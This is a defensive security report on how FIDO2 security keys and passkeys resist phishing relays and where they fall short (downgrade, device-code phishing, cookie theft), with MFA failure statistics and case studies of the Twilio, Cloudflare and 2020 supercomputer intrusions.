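Security keys and passkeys follow FIDO2, which combines two standards. WebAuthn covers the exchange between a website and the browser, and CTAP covers the exchange between the computer and an external security key. A laptop or phone can also do the security key's job, as *How many FIDO protocols are needed?* (2021) explains.

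### Registering a key

Suppose a company's sign-in page is at login.example.com, and an employee wants to add a security key.

1. The employee signs in and asks to add the key. The server sends the browser a random number, called a challenge, and the name of the site the key is for.
2. The browser checks that the page it is showing really belongs to that site, and passes the request to the security key.
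3. The employee touches the security key and usually enters a PIN. The security key then creates two linked numbers for this site alone. The private key stays inside the hardware and makes signatures. The public key can check those signatures but can't make them.
4. The server stores the public key with the employee's account.

A thief who breaks into the server and copies the public key gains nothing from it. One-time codes are worse in this respect because, as NIST points out, the server has to hold a copy of the secret that generates them.

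The server can also request an attestation, a signed statement of the security key's model. But none of these steps establishes who is touching the key. The server relies on the earlier sign-in to identify the user, so an attacker who is already in the account can register their own key.

### Signing in

At each later sign-in, the server sends a new challenge. NIST requires at least 64 bits, which allows about 18 quintillion values. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the address of the page that asked for the signature. It takes the address from its own connection, so a fake page can't supply a false one. The security key looks up the private key for that site, waits for a touch or PIN, and signs:

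signature = Sign(private key, A ‖ H(C))

Here C is the browser's record and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. A is data from the security key, including a hash of the site's name and flags that show whether the user touched the hardware and entered a PIN. The symbol ‖ means the two pieces are joined.

The server then checks that:

- the challenge in C is the one it has just sent
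- the address in C is its own
- the site name in A is its own, and the right flags are set
- the signature matches the public key on file

Changing a single character of C changes its fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches. Each sign-in uses a new challenge, so a recorded signature can't be reused.

### One relay attack, three second factors

Suppose an attacker copies the page to example-login.com and lures the employee there with an email or a phone call.

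| Step | One-time code | Approval prompt | Security key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The employee types a password into the fake page | The attacker has the password | The attacker has the password | The attacker has the password |
| 2. The attacker enters it at the real site | The site asks for a code | The site sends a prompt to the employee's phone | The site sends a challenge |
| 3. The attacker passes the request on | The fake page asks for the code | The fake page says to expect a prompt | The fake page asks the browser for a signature for login.example.com |
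| 4. The employee responds | Types the code | Presses "approve" | Can't respond, because the browser refuses the request |
| 5. The attacker completes the sign-in | Gets a session | Gets a session | Has no signature to send |

The attack against a security key fails at step 4, where the browser compares the page's address with the site name in the request. The attacker could ask for a signature for example-login.com instead, but the security key has no private key for that site. Even if a faulty browser let the request through, the server would find the wrong address in the signed record. These checks fit NIST's definition of phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person signing in).

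Neither typing in a code nor matching a number ties the sign-in to one session, so a fake page can relay either one to the real site. Attackers use ready-made kits to do this, and Proofpoint, a security firm, names Evilginx, EvilProxy and Tycoon among the advanced ones. Datadog's *Behind the console* (2026) describes three web addresses, registered within 48 hours of each other in June, that imitated the sign-in page of Amazon's cloud and captured second-factor codes in real time. Staff at an AI company that rents its GPUs from Amazon would use the real page.

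When an employee signs in on a laptop with a passkey stored on a phone, the laptop may show a QR code for the phone to scan. A fake page could copy that code from the real site. NIST therefore also requires the phone and the computer to make contact over a short-range wireless link such as Bluetooth. An attacker relaying the code from abroad would be out of the phone's range.

WebAuthn depends on the company controlling its site's name. An attacker who redirected the company's real address to their own server, and obtained a fraudulent certificate for it, would pass the browser's check. NIST considers it safer to tie the sign-in to the specific encrypted connection, as US government smart cards do. A milder problem arises if a company registers keys for all of example.com, because a hijacked page on a forgotten subdomain could then request signatures. The server can block this attack by accepting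 only signatures made at the exact address of its sign-in page.

### What the proofs cover

Cryptographers have checked this reasoning formally. They write down what each party sends and what an attacker may do, then try to prove that any attacker who gets in without the private key could also forge signatures or break the hash function, which experts believe nobody can do. In *Provable Security Analysis of FIDO2*, Barbosa, Boldyreva and colleagues (2020) confirmed that WebAuthn sign-in is secure. They could prove CTAP secure only in a weak sense, found several design flaws in it and proposed a replacement. They later corrected their proofs and revised their model of the two standards combined. Bindel, Cremers and Zhao (2022) extended the analysis to newer versions of both standards in *FIDO2, CTAP 2.1, and WebAuthn 2*.

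The weakness in CTAP matters little against a fake page, since an attacker has to be on the employee's computer or near the security key to exploit it. It matters more if the computer is infected. The proofs are about parties that follow the rules, so they apply only if the browser reports the true address, nobody has tampered with the device, and the right person registered the key. Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues (2021) likewise list the FIDO server and the user's software as trusted in their slides for *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?*

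These assumptions don't always hold. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) cites an earlier finding that FIDO2 is not provably secure against malware, and demonstrates a practical attack in which the attacker runs a session alongside the user's. *CTRAPS* (2024) presents further attacks on CTAP that work whatever cryptography the security key uses, and that existing formal analyses don't cover. *Privacy and Security of FIDO2 Revisited* (Barbosa, Boldyreva and colleagues, 2025) concludes that every earlier analysis it discusses has at least one limitation, such as assuming a trusted set-up that would be impractical.

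The result in the table still holds, but this work means that a security key protects much better against a stranger with a fake website than against malware on a researcher's laptop. For example, an infected laptop could show a manager a request to read log files while submitting one to read model weights, and the manager's touch would approve the request for the weights. *FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) proposes also showing the details on a second device, and its formal proof covers the case where one of the two devices is infected. The full guarantee holds only if the user reads the second screen. Checking it would be a lot of trouble for everyday sign-ins, but might be worth it for the few approvals that release weights.

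### Falling back to a weaker factor

Most sign-in pages have a link for people who don't have their security key with them. In a downgrade attack, the fake page shows a false error for the key and asks for a code instead, while the attacker chooses the code option on the real site. The attack then proceeds as in the first column of the table.

Ulqinaku and colleagues tested whether people would fall for this attack. Of the participants who used FIDO as their second factor, 55% did, and the researchers judged that another 35% might in practice. That leaves only about one in ten who could confidently be considered protected, even though FIDO never fails in the table. The attack succeeded through the weaker option, which participants had no reason to think was dangerous.

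Later demonstrations made the attack easier to automate. Yaniv Miron, a Proofpoint researcher, adapted a relay kit to push users towards weaker factors. Nobody had seen criminals use his technique when CyberInsider's *New downgrade attack threatens security of FIDO passkeys* covered it. A real attack that another firm, Expel, reported in July 2025 as a bypass of FIDO was actually a downgrade, according to Creative Collaboration's *Phishers have found a way to downgrade—not bypass—FIDO MFA* (2025). Push Security's *Authorization phishing* now calls downgrades increasingly common but gives no figure there. Push sells browser security, so it has some commercial interest in the claim.

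A company closes this gap by removing every weaker factor from the account, so that the real site offers no alternative. Meeting NIST's middle level isn't enough, because services at that level must offer a phishing-resistant option but don't have to require it. US federal agencies do have to require it for their own staff. The company also has to look for less visible alternatives, such as the app-specific passwords that some services issue for older programs that can't handle a second factor. Push mentions that attackers have got round passkeys by phishing for these passwords.

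### Approving the attacker's session on the genuine site

Device-code phishing gets past a security key even if the account has no weaker factor. It abuses a sign-in method designed for devices such as televisions, where typing a password is awkward. The device displays a short code. The user opens the provider's sign-in page on a phone or laptop, enters the code and signs in, and the provider then sends access tokens to the device.

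In the attack, the "device" is a program on the attacker's computer. The attacker requests a code, sends it to the employee with a plausible story, and waits. The employee types the code into the real Microsoft page and signs in, with a security key if the company requires one. Every WebAuthn check succeeds because the address is genuine, the challenge is fresh and the employee is present. The tokens then go to the attacker. Security Point Break's *Phishing kits abuse Microsoft login codes to steal cloud access* (2026) explains that the victim has authenticated the attacker's session.

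Device code phishing spread quickly in 2026. In January it was a niche technique associated with Russian state-linked campaigns, according to Push Security's *Device code phishing in 2026*. Six months later Push was tracking 18 kits and had seen a 37-fold rise in detections. Some of the kits, including Tycoon, began as relay kits, so criminals who already rented one could add the new method with little effort. The rise started from a very low base, though, and detections don't show how many people were deceived. Okta's *Device code phishing* also describes a surge and says attackers have had "striking success", but that phrase doesn't tell us what share of attacks succeeded.

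Attackers now use AI companies' names as bait. TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* covers a Push Security report from November on invitations to events that don't exist. The attackers used device codes against Microsoft accounts and a relay against Google accounts. A security key should therefore have protected a Google account with no weaker factor enabled, but not a Microsoft account. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes similar lures that imitate ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Claude, and stresses that nobody had broken into those services. Neither campaign shows that attackers were targeting AI companies' own staff. But researchers routinely receive invitations to AI events, and probably check them less carefully than messages about passwords.

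The remedy is to switch off device-code sign-in at the identity provider. In a notice about a kit called Kali365, IC3 (2026), the FBI's complaint centre, recommends restricting device-code sign-in and blocking transfers of a sign-in from a computer to a phone. It advises companies that can't block device codes completely to exempt emergency accounts, so that administrators don't lock themselves out. Those accounts usually have extensive privileges, so they need some other protection.

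Blocking device codes completely may be harder at an AI company than elsewhere. Okta notes that organisations use them for ordinary staff work as well as for televisions. Command-line tools are a natural example, because a researcher logged in to a remote machine often has no browser there. The company could allow device codes for a few named tools and refuse them for email and documents, but a thief could still target whatever those tools can access.

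### Stealing the session afterwards

A security key doesn't protect the session token issued after sign-in, which the browser usually stores in a cookie. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes how malware copies cookies already in the browser, or waits for the user to sign in to something new and copies the new cookies. It sends them to the attacker, who can then continue the session in his own browser.

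Token binding defends against cookie theft by tying the session to a private key that can't leave the computer. In Google's version, device-bound session credentials, Chrome creates a key pair when the session starts. On Windows, it keeps the private key in the TPM, a security chip (Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*). During the session, the site can ask for proof that the user is still on the same device. A thief who has only the cookie can't give that proof, so he loses access once the site asks for it.

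Google announced the feature in April 2024 and released it to Windows users this spring, in Chrome 145 according to Rubery's post or Chrome 146 according to Google's security blog. Since late May it has been on by default for Google Workspace customers using Chrome on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). In April Google said macOS would follow in an upcoming release, but the May announcement covered only Windows. Other websites have to add support for the feature. So an AI company whose researchers use Macs or Linux, and whose internal tools haven't adopted it, may get little protection from it so far.

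Even where it is available, the binding has limits. Malware can still act through the employee's own browser while the computer is on, which is presumably why Google claims only to reduce the risk. The binding also doesn't help after a successful relay attack, because the attacker's machine did the signing in and any binding would tie the session to that machine. Because it is a browser feature, it doesn't protect tokens held by command-line tools.

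Security keys can't protect tokens held by suppliers. Staff often connect outside apps to their work accounts, and the supplier's servers then keep tokens that let the app read mail or files. Push Security reports that the hosting company Vercel was breached in April 2026 through an app connected to its Google Workspace, after someone had compromised the AI software supplier behind the app. Strong sign-in would not have stopped the attacker, because Vercel's staff had already authorised the app. A company can reduce this risk by approving apps centrally, giving each one as little access as possible, and accepting its tokens only from the supplier's known servers. It may be simplest to refuse any app that reads research documents.

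**Managed-device checks.** Unlike token binding, a rule that staff may sign in only from company computers stops a relay. The check is strongest when the computer proves its identity with a private key in its security chip, because an attacker can easily fake a browser's description of itself. NIST accepts such a device identity as a physical authenticator in its own right if the computer proves it through a secure protocol.

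A device check helps against stolen cookies only if the company repeats it during the session. It helps against device-code attacks only if the identity provider examines the attacker's computer, which would fail, rather than the employee's laptop, which would pass.

### The attacker's own key

An attacker who gets in once through any of these gaps can try to enrol a key or device of his own, as the telephone gangs do. Securonix's *Trusted login, stolen session* reports that in some campaigns this took only minutes and also gave the attacker a long-lived token. Changing the employee's password may not shut him out.

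The best restriction on enrolment is to require a fresh signature from an existing security key before the account accepts another one. The attacker might still ask the employee to touch their key again, so requiring a managed device also helps.

With attestation, the company can restrict enrolment to the security key model it issues, which stops the attacker from enrolling a passkey on his phone. He can still buy the same model in a shop, so ideally the company would also check that it handed out that particular key. NIST recommends attestation for federal agencies' own staff but warns that the information may be incomplete or inconsistent, and the agency has to decide in advance what to do in that case.

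NIST notes that there is no central list for cancelling WebAuthn keys, as there is for some older kinds of certificate. If an employee has registered keys separately with twenty applications, someone must check all twenty after an attack. With single sign-on there is mainly one place to check, but any sessions and tokens the attacker already holds must also be cancelled.

### Synced passkeys or hardware keys for the most powerful accounts

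A synced passkey stops a fake page as well as a security key does, because the browser checks the site's address in the same way for both. But a cloud service copies the passkey's private key to all of the user's devices, while a hardware-bound private key stays in the chip that created it. That chip can be in a separate security key or built into a laptop.

NIST bars synced passkeys from its top assurance level for this reason, and lists several risks of syncing. Some services let users share a passkey with another person's device. An attacker could also break into the cloud service itself, or use the cloud account's recovery process to get the passkeys without access to any of the victim's devices.

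Account recovery is probably the most serious of these for an AI company. If a researcher's work passkey synced to a personal account, as the Cisco employee's work password had, an attacker who talked his way through that account's recovery process might get the passkey too. The employer can avoid this by keeping passkeys in accounts and on devices it manages, and by restricting account recovery and passkey sharing.

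With those restrictions, synced passkeys seem a reasonable choice for most staff. An employee who breaks a phone still has the passkey on a laptop, so fewer people need the help desk to restore their access. Synced passkeys are also convenient, and a company that makes sign-in too awkward may end up granting exceptions.

The case for hardware-bound keys is much stronger for people who can approve access to model weights, administer the identity provider or change the cluster's software. There are few of them, so the extra cost is small, and a single stolen login could do enormous damage. Requiring hardware-bound keys is fairly easy to enforce, because each WebAuthn credential carries a flag that shows whether it can sync, and the identity provider can refuse any that can.

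Someone who loses their only security key has to go through account recovery, a process attackers often exploit. NIST recommends registering more than one authenticator for this reason. If the company gives each of these employees two security keys in person, and they keep one somewhere safe, someone who loses the first can sign in with the second and register a replacement without having to persuade anyone over the phone.

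## Sign-in records: how often each second factor failed

From analysing the protocols, we would expect a security key to stop a fake sign-in page and a one-time code to fail against it. Companies with millions of accounts can check this against real attacks, because their sign-in logs record which second factor an attacker faced and whether it stopped the attack. Researchers at Google and Microsoft have each published a large study using such records. The data are old, from 2018 and 2022, and the failure rates depend heavily on who was attacking.

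### Google's login challenges in 2018

When a sign-in looks unusual, for example because it comes from a new country, Google asks for extra proof of identity, called a challenge. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, measured how often attackers passed these challenges between February and May 2018. They had to establish which sign-ins were attacks, and used a different method for each kind of attacker:

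- For automated attacks, they sampled 300,000 sign-ins that Google's bot detector had flagged.
- For bulk phishing, they started with 400,000 accounts whose working passwords criminals had stolen. They looked for sign-ins that shared tools or other resources, a sign that one attacker was working through many accounts, and found 50,867 challenges.
- For targeted attacks, they took 214 accounts that Google had already identified as victims, and found 453 challenges.

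The researchers checked 100 of the automated sessions and 100 of the bulk phishing sessions by hand, and all 200 were real attacks. The table gives the share of challenges that attackers failed to pass, with 95% margins of error.

| Challenge | Automated | Bulk phishing | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Too few to give a rate |
| Approval prompt | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
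| Code from an app | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | Too few to give a rate |
| Code by text | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Question: your phone number | 100% (±16) | 26% (±1) | 50% (±20) |
| Question: where you last logged in | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | Too few to give a rate |

Codes sent by text message stopped every bot but failed about one in four times when used against a targeted attack. The column for targeted attacks is the most relevant to an AI company, but it has by far the least data.

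The security-key row adds little to the protocol analysis. Its error margins are so wide that it probably covers only a dozen or so attempts, and the targeted sample contained two, both of which failed. These results are consistent with the claim that keys stop phishing, but they would also be consistent with a key that let one attempt in ten through.

The last two rows show that bulk phishers usually knew the victim's phone number and last login location, probably because their fake pages had asked for them. This supports Mandiant's advice that help desks should not rely on questions about personal details.

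The percentages somewhat overstate how well the challenges worked, because Doerfler and colleagues counted a challenge as prevented whenever the attacker didn't pass it, even if he had skipped it to try another. Bulk phishers skipped 38% of text codes and 45% of approval prompts this way. The skipped challenge did stop the attacker at that point, but he may have got in through the other one. Bulk phishers passed 4% of all text codes, but about 6% of those they didn't skip. Measured by account, Google's whole system stopped 92% of the phishing attacks.

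### Microsoft's business accounts in 2022

Google's study covered its own users' accounts, most of them presumably personal. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) covers workplace accounts at Microsoft's identity provider, now called Entra ID.

Microsoft can't count break-ins directly, because many victims change their passwords and tell nobody. Specialists reviewed the logs of a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and decided which ones attackers had got into. Meyer and colleagues then estimated what share of all break-ins the specialists had found, and scaled up the count. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate drug use, which people tend to under-report.

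| | Accounts with MFA | Accounts without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins that reviewers confirmed | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of break-ins that reviews caught | 2.2% to 3.0% | 0.18% to 0.26% |
| Estimated total break-ins | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated share of accounts broken into | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The study's best-known finding is that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, but so did 99% of accounts without it. The percentages imply about 750 million accounts with MFA, and most of them probably faced no serious attack in those five months, so the finding is less impressive than it sounds.

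Comparing the two groups is more informative and gives a 99.2% lower risk with MFA. But the confirmed break-ins alone would give a reduction of about 91%. The rest comes from the scaling, which relies on an estimate that reviewers missed a far larger share of break-ins on accounts without MFA. Organisations also chose whether to require MFA, and those that required it were probably more careful in other ways.

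A smaller part of the study avoids some of these problems. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 that had MFA and that an attacker had tried to enter with the leaked password. MFA failed in 1.44% of them, or about 113 accounts. The failure rate was 1.66% for text codes, 0.99% for app codes and 0.97% for approval prompts. The study gives no rate for security keys.

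Approval prompts did better than text codes in both studies, although NIST ranks text codes higher. Doerfler and colleagues think Google's prompts did well partly because they showed the device and location of the sign-in. They add that text codes can stay valid for longer, and that attackers may have taken over some victims' phone numbers. NIST's ranking is based on attacks that send repeated prompts, which neither study measured separately. If few attackers in the studies used this method, the results would make prompts look safer than they are against a determined attacker.

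### Why the old rates don't describe 2026

Most attackers in these records seem to have had a password but no good way to get the one-time code. A relay attack gets both from the victim at once. The code's failure rate therefore depends mainly on how many attackers use relays.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that codes fail against 1% of attackers who have only a password and 50% of attackers who run a relay. If one attacker in a hundred uses a relay, codes fail about 1.5% of the time overall. If half of attackers use one, the same codes fail about 25% of the time.

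Criminals can now rent relay kits, and Okta saw a campaign that used relay pages in July 2026. Nobody has published 2026 failure rates by factor to replace the older ones in this comparison, but rates of around 1% are surely too low for an employee who is on the phone with an attacker.

Relays were already defeating codes during Microsoft's study period. That summer, one group of attackers collected thousands of them.

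### Twilio and Cloudflare

In July and August 2022, attackers texted employees of many companies links to copies of their Okta sign-in pages. *0ktapus campaign*, an analysis by the security firm Group-IB, identified 136 victim organisations, 114 of them in the United States. The attackers had collected 9,931 sets of credentials, and more than half (5,441) included a second-factor code. In the same months, Microsoft found that MFA failed in 1.44% of attacks with leaked passwords. The two figures measure different things, since a captured code may have expired before anyone used it, and Group-IB's count doesn't show how many companies the attackers got into.

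Two of the targets were Cloudflare, which runs network and security services, and Twilio, which delivers text messages for other companies. They make a natural comparison because they faced very similar attacks at around the same time.

At least 76 Cloudflare employees received the messages within a minute on 20 July, according to Cloudflare (2022). Three of them entered their usernames and passwords on the fake page, which sent the details to the attacker and was also built to ask for a one-time code. Cloudflare requires a security key for every application instead of such codes, and had used only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021, according to a later Cloudflare post. The attacker tried the stolen passwords on the real sign-in page but couldn't get past the security key requirement.

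Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) states that the company discovered a breach on 4 August, after attackers had tricked some employees into giving up their credentials. The attackers used these to reach internal administrative tools and customer information, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Twilio Reveals Further Security Breach*. Twilio locked them out on 9 August, SecurityWeek reports. The breach affected 209 of Twilio's more than 270,000 customers and 93 of about 75 million users of Authy, its app for one-time codes.

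The Twilio breach also affected other companies' sign-ins. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* says that Twilio was one of two services Okta used to send codes by text. When Okta learned that the attackers had accessed data relevant to Okta, it moved its text messages to the other provider. A company that relies on text codes therefore has to trust the firm that delivers them as well as the phone carrier.

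Security keys largely explain the difference for Cloudflare's three employees. In the logs, sign-in attempts with the correct password failed at the second factor. Staff training had already failed with those three people, so it can't explain that result.

But the companies differed in other ways. Cloudflare has a security team on duty around the clock and encourages staff to report anything suspicious, even though more than 90% of reports are harmless. Reports arrived almost immediately, and within three minutes of the first messages the team had confirmed that company devices could no longer open the fake site. The hosting provider took it down about half an hour later. These steps probably kept more employees from entering passwords. The fake page also tried to install remote-control software on victims' computers, which a security key would not have prevented. Nobody at Cloudflare reached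 that step, and the company says its other software would have blocked the installation.

Twilio may also have been an easier target because the attackers already knew it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the same group had probably tricked a Twilio employee by phone on 29 June and seen some customers' contact details, and that Twilio shut the group out within 12 hours.

There is less direct evidence about Twilio's second factor than about Cloudflare's. CRN's *Twilio Says It Suffered Another Data Breach This Past Summer* reports that Twilio said it adopted stronger two-factor processes afterwards, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that attackers could relay its earlier second factor. Cloudflare also sells several of the products it credits for its defence, and a company that resists an attack has more reason to publish the story than one that doesn't. A list of all 136 organisations, with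 the second factor each used and whether the attackers got in, would be much stronger evidence than these two cases.

### The newest counts

More recent figures show how intrusions began rather than how often a second factor failed. They come from security firms that count cases among their own clients and sell protection against the attacks they describe.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) lists exploited software flaws as the most common way in, at 32% of intrusions in 2025, with phone phishing at 11% and email phishing at 6%. The full report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), explains that these are shares of the investigations where Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in. Stolen credentials accounted for 9%, down from 16% the year before. Insiders accounted for 6%. Most were North Korean IT workers, but Mandiant also found gangs bribing employees and contractors for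 their logins.

Email phishing accounted for 22% of cases in 2022. Mandiant has since begun counting live conversations separately from email, so some of the fall may come from that change. The shares are also very different for cloud break-ins alone, where phone phishing accounted for 23% and software flaws for only 6%, SecurityWeek reports. Those figures are probably a better guide for an AI company that keeps its documents and much of its computing in the cloud.

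CrowdStrike (2026), another large security firm, reports that phone-phishing intrusions doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, after rising by 134% from 2024 to 2025. It counts intrusions that its own analysts detected and that probably began with a phone call. More clients or better detection would raise that count even if attackers made no more calls. But those changes alone probably don't explain a doubling in six months, and Mandiant's cases also suggest an increase. In one intrusion, a gang stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account, so a security team that first reviewed the alert an hour later would have been too late.

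### Why a share of intrusions is not a success rate

Phone phishing began 11% of the intrusions in Mandiant's data. That figure doesn't measure how often calls succeed, because it leaves out every company where the attack failed. If 11 of 100 intrusions began by phone, attackers might have called 55 companies and succeeded at one in five, or called 1,100 and succeeded at one in a hundred.

An attack method's share of intrusions can also change because other methods become more or less common. If companies fixed their software faster and intrusions through software flaws fell from 32 to 10, the total would fall from 100 to 78. Phone phishing's share would then rise from 11% to 14%, even though the number of successful calls stayed the same.

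The same problem affects a popular argument for MFA, that about 99% of compromised accounts don't have it. Meyer and colleagues calculate 99.17% for 2022, when roughly half of the accounts they studied had MFA. If 99% of accounts had MFA and it protected each one just as well, only about 56% of compromised accounts would lack it, so MFA would look much less useful.

To judge a second factor from a list of compromised accounts, we also need to know how many accounts use it. Meyer and colleagues report that MFA use rose by more than 400% between 2019 and 2022, but they don't separate security keys from text codes. Their figure can't show how widely organisations used phishing-resistant sign-in then, let alone in 2026.

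## Stolen logins at supercomputing centres

The sign-in records from Google and Microsoft cover email and office accounts. The best public record of attacks on large clusters comes from supercomputing centres at universities and government laboratories, which had to explain long shutdowns to their users.

Like an AI company's training cluster, these centres have many users who log in remotely, submit jobs that run for days and keep their files on shared storage. In *High-Performance Computing Security*, a NIST guide, Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) mention GPUs for AI training as common equipment and note that researchers may value security only as long as it doesn't slow their work down. Long jobs also delay software updates. Davenport (2026) explains in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers* that emptying the University of Bath's cluster of running jobs could take a week or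 more, so administrators updated its software only about once a year.

Public supercomputing centres differ from AI companies' clusters mainly in what a thief would find there. Bath barred sensitive data from its cluster, and half of the 400 users were students. An AI company keeps its most valuable files on its cluster, so it probably attracts more capable thieves. But the company employs its users and can give them managed laptops and security keys, while a public centre has to accept researchers from many institutions with whatever computers they own. The centres' experience is therefore a better guide to what intruders do inside a cluster than to how often they would get into an AI company's cluster.

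### The intrusions of May 2020

In May 2020, intruders used stolen SSH credentials to get into supercomputers across Europe. INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020) reports nearly a dozen affected supercomputers and data centres, including some in Switzerland, Germany and Britain. WeLiveSecurity (2020) also reports victims in China and North America.

The University of Edinburgh took Britain's national supercomputer, ARCHER, offline and had to replace every password and SSH key, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The Jülich research centre in Germany shut down three systems, and the technical university in Dresden shut down one, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*. The Swiss national centre suspended all external access, SecurityWeek reports.

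The intruders moved between centres through researchers' accounts. Researchers typically start on a university machine and move up to larger ones, so many have accounts at several centres. SSH made the intruders' movement easier, according to Davenport, who led Bath's response. Typing a password for every connection is tedious, so users copy the public half of an SSH key to each machine they use. They can leave the private half without a passphrase, and the administrator of the destination machine has no way to check. SSH also keeps a list of the machines a user has connected to, and many users have a second file with the username and key for each one. An intruder in one account could read these files to find other machines, and could log in to them if the private key was there too, without a passphrase.

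Bath's timeline shows how hard it was to keep up:

- **11 May, 11:23 pm.** A warning about ARCHER reached Bath's system administrator under a vague subject line.
- **12 May.** The team started work after lunch and found that one account had access to Bath's cluster, Balena. Just after 6 pm, Davenport authorised a temporary stop to outgoing connections.
- **13 May.** The administrator concluded that the intruder had got into Balena, and by 3:27 pm it was offline, 40 hours after the warning.
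- **22 May.** Balena returned to service.

Bath later concluded that the attack began on 3 May, so the intruder may have had eight days before anyone there heard about it. Another British centre found two hidden files left by the intruder. One gave root access (full administrator rights), and the other was probably a tool for altering logs. With root access an intruder can read every user's files, including any keys stored there, so one stolen login can lead to hundreds more. When Balena came back online, Bath still didn't know how the intruder had gained root access and couldn't be sure it had fixed the weakness.

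The cluster, Balena, also used the same passwords as the rest of the university. If the intruder had recorded a password there, he could have used it for email or for the online exams that began the following week. Davenport found no evidence that he had, but required everyone who had used Balena during the attack to change their password. He decided against a reset for all 25,000 people at the university. An AI company with single sign-on could also have to decide how many passwords to reset after an intrusion on its cluster.

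Warnings spread mostly through personal contacts. Jülich told the German branch of Cray, the maker of ARCHER, which told Cray's British branch, which told ARCHER's staff. Davenport also found that a spam filter was catching his team's emails about the incident. AI companies are direct competitors, so they may well warn each other even more slowly unless they arrange a channel in advance.

### What the intruders wanted

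Most news reports described the attacks as cryptocurrency mining, in which an intruder uses someone else's computers to earn digital coins. EGI (2020), which coordinates research computing across Europe, confirmed mining malware "in some instances". According to SecurityWeek, EGI's security team described two separate incidents that might or might not be connected. Nobody has shown that the same people attacked every centre. HotHardware's *Supercomputers Across The EU Are Being Targeted By Hackers To Mine Cryptocurrency* reports that similar file names and network traces suggested a single group, but that there was no official proof.

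Davenport and others at Bath doubted that mining was the purpose of the attack and thought it might be camouflage. They found signs that the intruder had been preparing something, but no evidence either way on whether he had taken any data. Six years later, Davenport writes that people without access to classified information still don't know what the attack was. An AI company that found mining software on its cluster would be unwise to assume that the intruder had left the model weights alone.

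It is also unclear how the intruders got their first credentials. The security firm Cado, which examined the malware, thought the logins were stolen from people at universities, according to ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. EGI couldn't confirm how they were stolen, WeLiveSecurity reports. These cases are therefore good evidence of how an intrusion spreads from one stolen login, but they don't show that phishing or phone calls work against researchers.

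### Stakkato, 2003 to 2005

An earlier intruder used stolen passwords in much the same way. Wikipedia's *Stakkato* describes attacks by someone using that name, allegedly a Swedish hacker, from at least December 2003 until May 2005. The targets included NASA, the US military, the San Diego Supercomputer Center and several universities. Stakkato exploited flaws in the operating system's core that work only for someone already logged in, so an ordinary user's account was enough to start with.

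Some of these attacks hit TeraGrid, a network that linked American supercomputing centres. In *Improved grid security posture through multi-factor authentication*, Hazlewood, Kovatch and colleagues blame reusable passwords for how widely the attacks spread.

The intruders of 2020 stole SSH credentials instead, but the rest of the attack was similar. They logged in as a real user, gained root access through a flaw in the machine, and used other stolen logins to reach the next centre. SSH keys had improved security in that nobody can capture them by listening to network traffic. Davenport argues that SSH was suited to defending against outsiders, including eavesdroppers, but not against an attacker who already has a user's account.

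A stolen copy of a plain SSH key keeps working, just as a stolen password does. *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* (2020) reports that investigators identified two underlying faults after the attacks, a lack of strong authentication and careless handling of SSH keys. Each of the fixes below addresses one of these faults.

### A second factor at the login machine

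The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) had been trying to add a second login factor for years before the 2020 attacks. In 2013 it announced a trial of Toopher, a product that used the location of a user's phone to make the second check nearly invisible. TACC's director wanted more security "while not imposing barriers to using the systems" (insideHPC, *TACC to Test Pilot Toopher Authentication Technology*, 2013). Another company then bought Toopher, and the partnership ended. TACC looked at four commercial alternatives, including YubiKeys, and found them all too expensive (TACC, 2016).

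TACC built its own MFA system from open-source software. *Securing HPC* (2017) describes how TACC introduced it in phases on systems with more than 10,000 accounts. The paper lists user support, cost and licensing among the difficult decisions for a centre of that size. A phased introduction helps with support because the help desk doesn't have to enrol everyone in the same week.

TACC users now log in with a single-use six-digit code from an app or a text message. This would defeat an intruder who has only a stolen password, as in the Stakkato attacks, but it is much weaker against phone phishing and SIM swaps. TACC's choice made sense for a public centre with thousands of outside users and a limited budget. An AI company with a few hundred researchers can afford two security keys for each of them.

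NERSC, a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre in California, also requires a password and a one-time code. *What Deploying MFA Taught Us about Changing Infrastructure* (2019) reports that the harder problems in introducing MFA there were "largely social rather than technical".

Some centres rely on the user's home institution to check the second factor. Prout, Arcand and colleagues argue in *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication* (2019) that this makes a stolen account easier to notice, because people use their main work account more often than an account at a distant cluster. It also helps the cluster's operators find out when somebody changes jobs. But the cluster then depends on the home institution's help desk, as at Isambard-AI.

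### Keys that expire in a day

MFA at login doesn't help much if users can then install a permanent SSH key that skips it. NERSC used to allow such keys, which NERSC's *Using sshproxy* describes as never expiring. It has since banned them and issues short-lived certificates through a service called sshproxy:

1. The user runs a small program on a laptop and enters a password and a one-time code.
2. The service creates a new SSH key and a certificate for it. NERSC signs the certificate, which contains an expiry date, by default 24 hours later.
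3. The program saves the key and certificate on the laptop.
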